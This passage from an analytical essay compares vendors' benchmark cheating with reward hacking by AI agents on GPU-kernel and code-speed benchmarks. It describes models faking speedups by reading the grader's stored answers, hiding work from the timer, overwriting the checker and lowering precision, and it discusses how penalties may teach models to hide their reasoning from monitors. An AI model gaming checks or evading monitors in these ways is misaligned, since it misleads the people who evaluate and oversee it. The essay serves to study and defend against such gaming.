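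ATI, Nvidia, Samsung and OnePlus all faced a second accusation within two years of the first, so bad publicity alone did not reliably stop them. Fewer phone makers seem to have boosted benchmark scores after 2013, but the benchmarks had also changed, so publicity may not be the only reason.

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody caught, which distorts the comparison. Suppose 60 products recognise a benchmark by name and testers catch 20% of them, while 40 use subtler methods and testers catch 2.5%. The public will hear of 12 cases of the first kind and one of the second, so name matching will seem to account for 92% of cheating when the true figure is 60%. The delays in the table are probably also too short, because they leave out tricks that nobody has found yet.

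The count of repeat offenders may be biased because reviewers watch a company more closely once they have caught it, so they may find its second offence while missing another company's first. AnandTech's 2013 survey avoided some of this bias by testing phones and tablets from many makers for the same behaviour, but it covered only one kind of trick.

A lack of known cases is also hard to interpret. Some vendors marked "none known" in the table may have stopped cheating, while others may be hiding it better. MLPerf has had no comparable public scandal, which could mean its rules work, but its members also settle disputes in private, so violations may not become public.

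## The same behaviour in AI systems rewarded for speed

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The system times the kernels and builds on the fastest. Sakana said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reported that some of the results were bogus. A Twitter user had examined the kernels and found that the system was exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

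Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of 250 PyTorch tasks. In each task, the AI system has to write a faster program that gives the same answers. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do nothing but still pass, because the harness reads their output from the part of memory that holds the correct answer.

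Sakana's researchers later rebuilt the system and examined KernelBench more carefully. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The lower average covers fewer tasks, so it isn't a corrected score for the same work, but the flawed tasks accounted for most of the apparent gain.

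Anyone who uses Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels still has to screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the paper rejected it and tried the next fastest.

### Recognising the test

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported a clear case of signature detection in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 was given the task of writing a fast kernel. Its program instead searched the running software for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the graphics processor to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time. o3 wrote in a code comment that anywhere else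 the program would run a real kernel. Samsung's Galaxy S4 also behaved differently when it recognised a benchmark, but it still did the computation the benchmark required.

o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on METR's broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or at least 30%. METR suggests that this was partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. In one RE-Bench task, it hacked every run. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the task that METR found most hackable was to speed up a script that trains a model, while leaving the resulting weights almost unchanged. The obvious shortcut is to copy the finished weights and skip the training.

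A program can also behave differently depending on whether the harness is timing it or checking its answers. The SWE-fficiency benchmark has a detector for this. *PerfAgent* (2026) found that the detector missed other common hacks and that an AI judge from another benchmark was better at catching them, so the paper combined the two.

Other systems fit their code to the test without checking for it by name, as Intel's compiler did with xalancbmk. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) gave 12 optimization tasks to AI agents, which can edit files and run programs on their own. One agent studied how the validation program exercised the code, then rewrote the code to suit it. The highest speedup from any shortcut in the study was 492.8 times. When agents repeated the affected tasks under stricter instructions, the valid speedups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times.

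*PERFOPT-Bench* compares the agent's method with profile-guided optimization, which is similar to the feedback-directed optimization that SPEC allows in peak scores. The paper accepts that tuning for one fixed workload can be good engineering, and proposes counting a speedup only if it remains when the tester substitutes equivalent data. Cache blocking in matrix300 would also have passed this perturbation test.

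### Leaving out work

In the GSO benchmark, models try to speed up real open-source software. In one case, a Gemini model had to make the Python library Pydantic create new data types faster. The model deleted the code that registers each type so that other parts of a program can find it. Creating types became much quicker, but programs could no longer save objects of those types. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by GSO's developers, explains that the tests never tried to save such an object. Oracle's discrete transactions also omitted something that a benchmark didn't need, but Oracle documented the omission and let customers decide whether to use the option.

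A Claude model used a subtler shortcut. The task was to select rows from a table, which is about 100 times faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The human expert's solution checked every number in the list, but the model's checked only the first, middle and last. Given the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, the model's code finds 0, 2 and 4 in the right places, treats the list as consecutive, and returns row 3 instead of row 7. It passed the tests because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never has the right numbers in all three places. Intel's faulty eqntott code passed SPEC's check for a similar reason.

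GSO's developers had GPT-5 judge each attempt several times and took the majority verdict. GPT-5 classified about 30% of attempts as hacks, and hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. GSO gives credit only for reaching 95% of the expert's speedup, and at that threshold the rate fell to between 1 and 5%. Most of the hacks were therefore too crude to earn credit, but o3 still dropped from second to sixth place when GSO's developers adjusted the ranking for hacks.

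Some kernels skip work without cheating. One kind of KernelBench task applied the softmax function to a list of numbers and then took the average. Softmax always produces numbers that add up to 1, so the average of a four-number list is always 0.25. A kernel that returns 0.25 immediately is correct and extremely fast. MLPerf would accept this as a mathematically equivalent calculation, and Internet Explorer 9 deleted SunSpider's unused calculation on similar grounds. The fault is in the task, and KernelBench's developers repaired or replaced many such tasks, but kept some odd-looking ones that reflected normal use.

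### Lower precision and stored answers

Lower precision was the most common trick in Nvidia's study *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents optimize 235 kernels taken from real AI models, and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. In 259 of them (6.4% of all submissions), the code calculated with 16-bit numbers where the task called for 32-bit ones, then converted the results back to 32 bits. A 16-bit number can store 1,234.567 only as 1,235, and the conversion doesn't restore the lost digits.

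ATI's driver similarly reduced texture quality in Quake III to gain speed. Whether using lower precision counts as cheating also depends on the rules. Lin and colleagues allow the code to use lower precision internally if its inputs and outputs have the same format and the answers stay within a tight margin of error.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) shows how much stored answers can inflate a speed score. Its harness normally changes the input data between timed runs. When the researchers deliberately kept the data fixed, the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that recognised an input it had already seen and returned the previous result. The measured speedup was 5,309 times, but on new inputs the program was 20 times as fast as the baseline, so the fixed data had inflated the score by a factor of about 265.

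In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a speed reward and found that a kernel that identifies a cached input only by its location in memory can return an old result for a new input. The old result was sometimes close enough to the right one to pass. The nearest vendor precedent is V8's cache of sines and cosines, which exploited SunSpider's reuse of three angles, but V8 always returned the right value.

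With its full protections on, *HPCAgent-Bench* flagged only 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (0.5%) for manual inspection. Lin and colleagues rejected a far larger share, but the two studies used different models, tasks and checks, so the difference is weak evidence of which models are more honest.

### Hiding time from the clock

The model that Li and colleagues trained also found a flaw in KernelBench's timer. A graphics processor can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. The timer measured only the main stream, so work on other streams could continue after it stopped. If the original and new programs both took 9 milliseconds, but the new program's main stream finished after 0.5, KernelBench would report an 18-fold speedup.

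Of the 250 programs the model produced, 82 (32.8%) used this flaw, and the average speedup was about 18 times. The first abstract of *CUDA-L1* claimed an average speedup of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449. The current version reports an average of 3.12, a maximum of 120 and a median of 1.42. A few very large speedups therefore raise even the corrected average considerably. SPEC avoids this distortion by using a geometric mean.

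Some browser engines had similarly postponed work until after Speedometer's timer stopped. Li and colleagues made their timer wait for every stream to finish, much as Speedometer 3.0 waits for the redraw.

Slowing the baseline is harder to match with an AI case. The FTC alleged that Intel's compiler produced unnecessarily slow code for rival processors. In the nearest AI case, the baseline was slow to begin with. An outside tester complained that the code generated by *CUDA-L1* got part of its lead from standard PyTorch features that anyone could also have switched on in the baseline. After removing those features and fixing the timing errors, the tester found speedups of less than 1.5 times on five randomly chosen problems.

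The developers responded by adding comparisons with stronger baselines, and they still report average speedups of 2.77 to 2.88 times over them. Five problems are too few to contradict those averages, especially when the average depends on a few extreme results. Nobody in this exchange accused the model of slowing the baseline.

### Tricks that vendors did not use

In 134 of the submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected (3.3% of the total), the code replaced the functions that measured its running time. METR caught o3 redefining "equals" so that the grader would mark any answer correct. In another task, o3 replaced the grader's evaluation function with one that always returned a perfect score.

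The vendors in the earlier cases changed how their own products behaved during a test, but none rewrote the benchmark's clock or answer checker. A vendor willing to do that could more easily have published a made-up score, and could not have defended either act as an optimization.

Some AI systems also avoided the task altogether. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that appeared in training, most of which left the computation to PyTorch. In some, the model's program contained a kernel but never ran it, or ran it and ignored the result. These programs may be no faster than the original, but they can still earn the part of the reward given for correct output.

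*Kevin* (2025) explains why training can reinforce such a poor strategy. Its developers first used a small model, which often couldn't write a working kernel and copied the original PyTorch code instead. Training methods of this kind commonly take a group of attempts at the same task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and get nothing, while the eighth is a copy that gets 0.1. The average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the copy's rescaled reward is about 2.6. It would be the same if the copy's original reward were 1.

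The developers switched to a more capable model, but it also took a shortcut, combining the simple steps of a calculation into one kernel and leaving PyTorch to do the step that took most of the time. They then gave no reward to any response that used PyTorch's own operations.

### How far the comparison with vendors holds

Vendors have reasons to limit their cheating. Motorola inspected Intel's compiled code, reviewers delisted phones, and buyers took Samsung to court. A model in training has no competitors or customers, and no sales to lose. Any behaviour that raises its score becomes more likely in later attempts, unless the designers notice and intervene.

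The comparison fits the companies that publish the speedups much better. Sakana and the developers of CUDA-L1 had reputations to protect, and both corrected their papers after outsiders found the errors. That process resembles Futuremark's audit of Nvidia's drivers, except that the AI developers had apparently believed the erroneous results from their own systems.

Training also involves far more trial and error than a vendor's engineers could manage. If an exploit turns up by chance in one attempt out of 1,000, it will appear about ten times in 10,000 attempts. The reward will then make it more common, even if the model never planned it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that letting an AI agent run code opens up many unintended ways to complete a task. A graphics driver had no comparable opportunity to alter the reviewer's timer.

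Some models seem to recognise what they are doing. METR showed o3 a plan it had made to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped, and it still planned to hack in most runs. METR had also paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

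Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, argues that the instructions in such tests are not always clear. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI's Astra model was told that it was being tested on its ability at chess, and it used a chess engine. Hoang repeated the experiment, and Astra used the engine in all 20 games. He argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

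Oracle likewise relied on a gap in the rules until the TPC closed it. Hoang's result suggests that a precise rule can work where a general appeal to honesty does not. But five games are too few to show that the behaviour disappeared. A model that still used the engine in 40% of games would have about an 8% chance of avoiding it in all five. Chess is also a different task from optimizing code, and Astra is a much newer model than o3.

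Training designers have a large advantage over benchmark owners because they can use new input data for every attempt and never reveal it. SPEC can't change a program every week, because buyers need to compare this month's scores with last month's. *HPCAgent-Bench* lets agents measure their speedup while they work, but calculates the final grade on different data generated from a secret seed. Its measuring tool also never shows an agent its program's output. Lin and colleagues keep their scoring baseline private.

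Hiding a test offers limited protection against cheating, because each reward gives the model some information about what the test accepts. KernelBench's developers report that when they fix one exploit, others appear that are often harder to detect.

They recommend calculating the shortest time physically possible, a check that vendors' critics rarely had. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the processor can do that at the same time. Any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be wrong. The check catches impossible times, but it would miss a kernel that cheats to cut its measured time from 1 millisecond to 0.5.

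The number of hacks reported also depends on how researchers define one. *SpecBench* (2026) records a hack if code runs faster than the baseline on the public test but not on the private one. The Qwen program whose speedup fell from 5,309 times to 20 would not count under that rule, because it was still faster than the baseline. The paper also measures the gap between the two results, which would show the drop.

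### A simple model of when gaming pays

The following model, which is the author's own, estimates how reliably a designer has to catch gaming to make it unprofitable. An honest attempt earns a reward h. A gamed attempt earns g if nobody catches it and loses c if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the average reward for gaming is

(1 − p)g − pc

Gaming pays if this is larger than h, which means

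p < (g − h)/(g + c)

Suppose honest work makes the code 1.5 times as fast, gaming makes it look 10 times as fast, and the reward equals the speedup. If a caught attempt simply gets zero, gaming pays until the designer catches more than 85% of cases. The table shows how a penalty or a limit on the reward changes this:

| Reward for gaming (g) | Honest reward (h) | Penalty (c) | Gaming pays if detection is below |
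|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 42.5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 100 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 10 | 17.9% |

Capping the reward helps because gaming usually produces much larger speedups than honest work does. Lin and colleagues use a capped score that gives 0.5 to a kernel that matches their baseline, 0.67 to one that closes half the gap to the physical limit, and 1 to one that reaches the limit. If a designer used this score as a reward, a model that could reliably close half the gap honestly might still get 1 by cheating. But cheating would have the higher expected reward only if it were detected less than 33% of the time, even with no penalty beyond losing the reward.

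METR's data allow a very rough estimate of how good detection was in 2025. METR searched one set of runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having an AI monitor read the transcripts. The first method found three hacks and the monitor found four, with two in common. If the methods worked independently, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The monitor alone would have caught about 67% of the hacks, and the two methods together 5 out of 6, or 83%. By the first row of the table, gaming would still bring a small net gain at a detection rate of 83%. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different, and METR warned that it had probably missed many hacks.

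### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the designer never punishes an honest attempt. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest optimizations and the penalty is 10. The average reward for honest work falls from 1.5 to 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.925. A model could get 1 by leaving the code unchanged, if the detector never flags unchanged code. A penalty large enough to discourage cheating might therefore also discourage useful work. The risk is greatest for clever optimizations, because they look most suspicious.

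False speedups can also be accidental. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that seemed 104 times as fast as PyTorch but was reading meaningless data. It passed Wafer's checks until the company added one for consistent output.

The size of a reward may also matter less than the formula implies, because many training methods rescale it, as in the example of the copied PyTorch code. Li and colleagues cap the rescaled value at 1.5, so the copy's 2.6 would count as 1.5. With the cap, training still pushes the model towards a single lucky hack, but less strongly.

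The most serious omission is that p can change during training. If a detector catches one kind of hack and misses another, penalising the first makes the second relatively more rewarding. The hacks that survive will be those the detector misses, so its measured success rate may be high while gaming continues. Lin and colleagues found submissions containing precompiled machine code disguised as text, which reviewers of the source code could not read.

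According to METR, OpenAI found that training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in cleverer ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. METR warned that, in the worst case, penalties could teach a model to disguise its reasoning about cheating or leave it out. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would then think the model had improved more than it had. Training can produce this kind of evasion without anyone intending it. When vendors adapted to detection, as Nvidia did with its drivers after Futuremark altered 3DMark03, their engineers had to study each new check and decide to evade it.

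This makes recent improvements hard to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be real progress, but METR warned in 2025 that if blatant hacking stopped, evaluators would have to look more carefully for subtle hacking before concluding that the problem was solved.

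METR prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring code, instead of punishing the model. In the formula, this lowers g and doesn't change c. Once an exploit earns no more reward than honest work, the model gains nothing by using it or hiding it, whatever the rate of detection.
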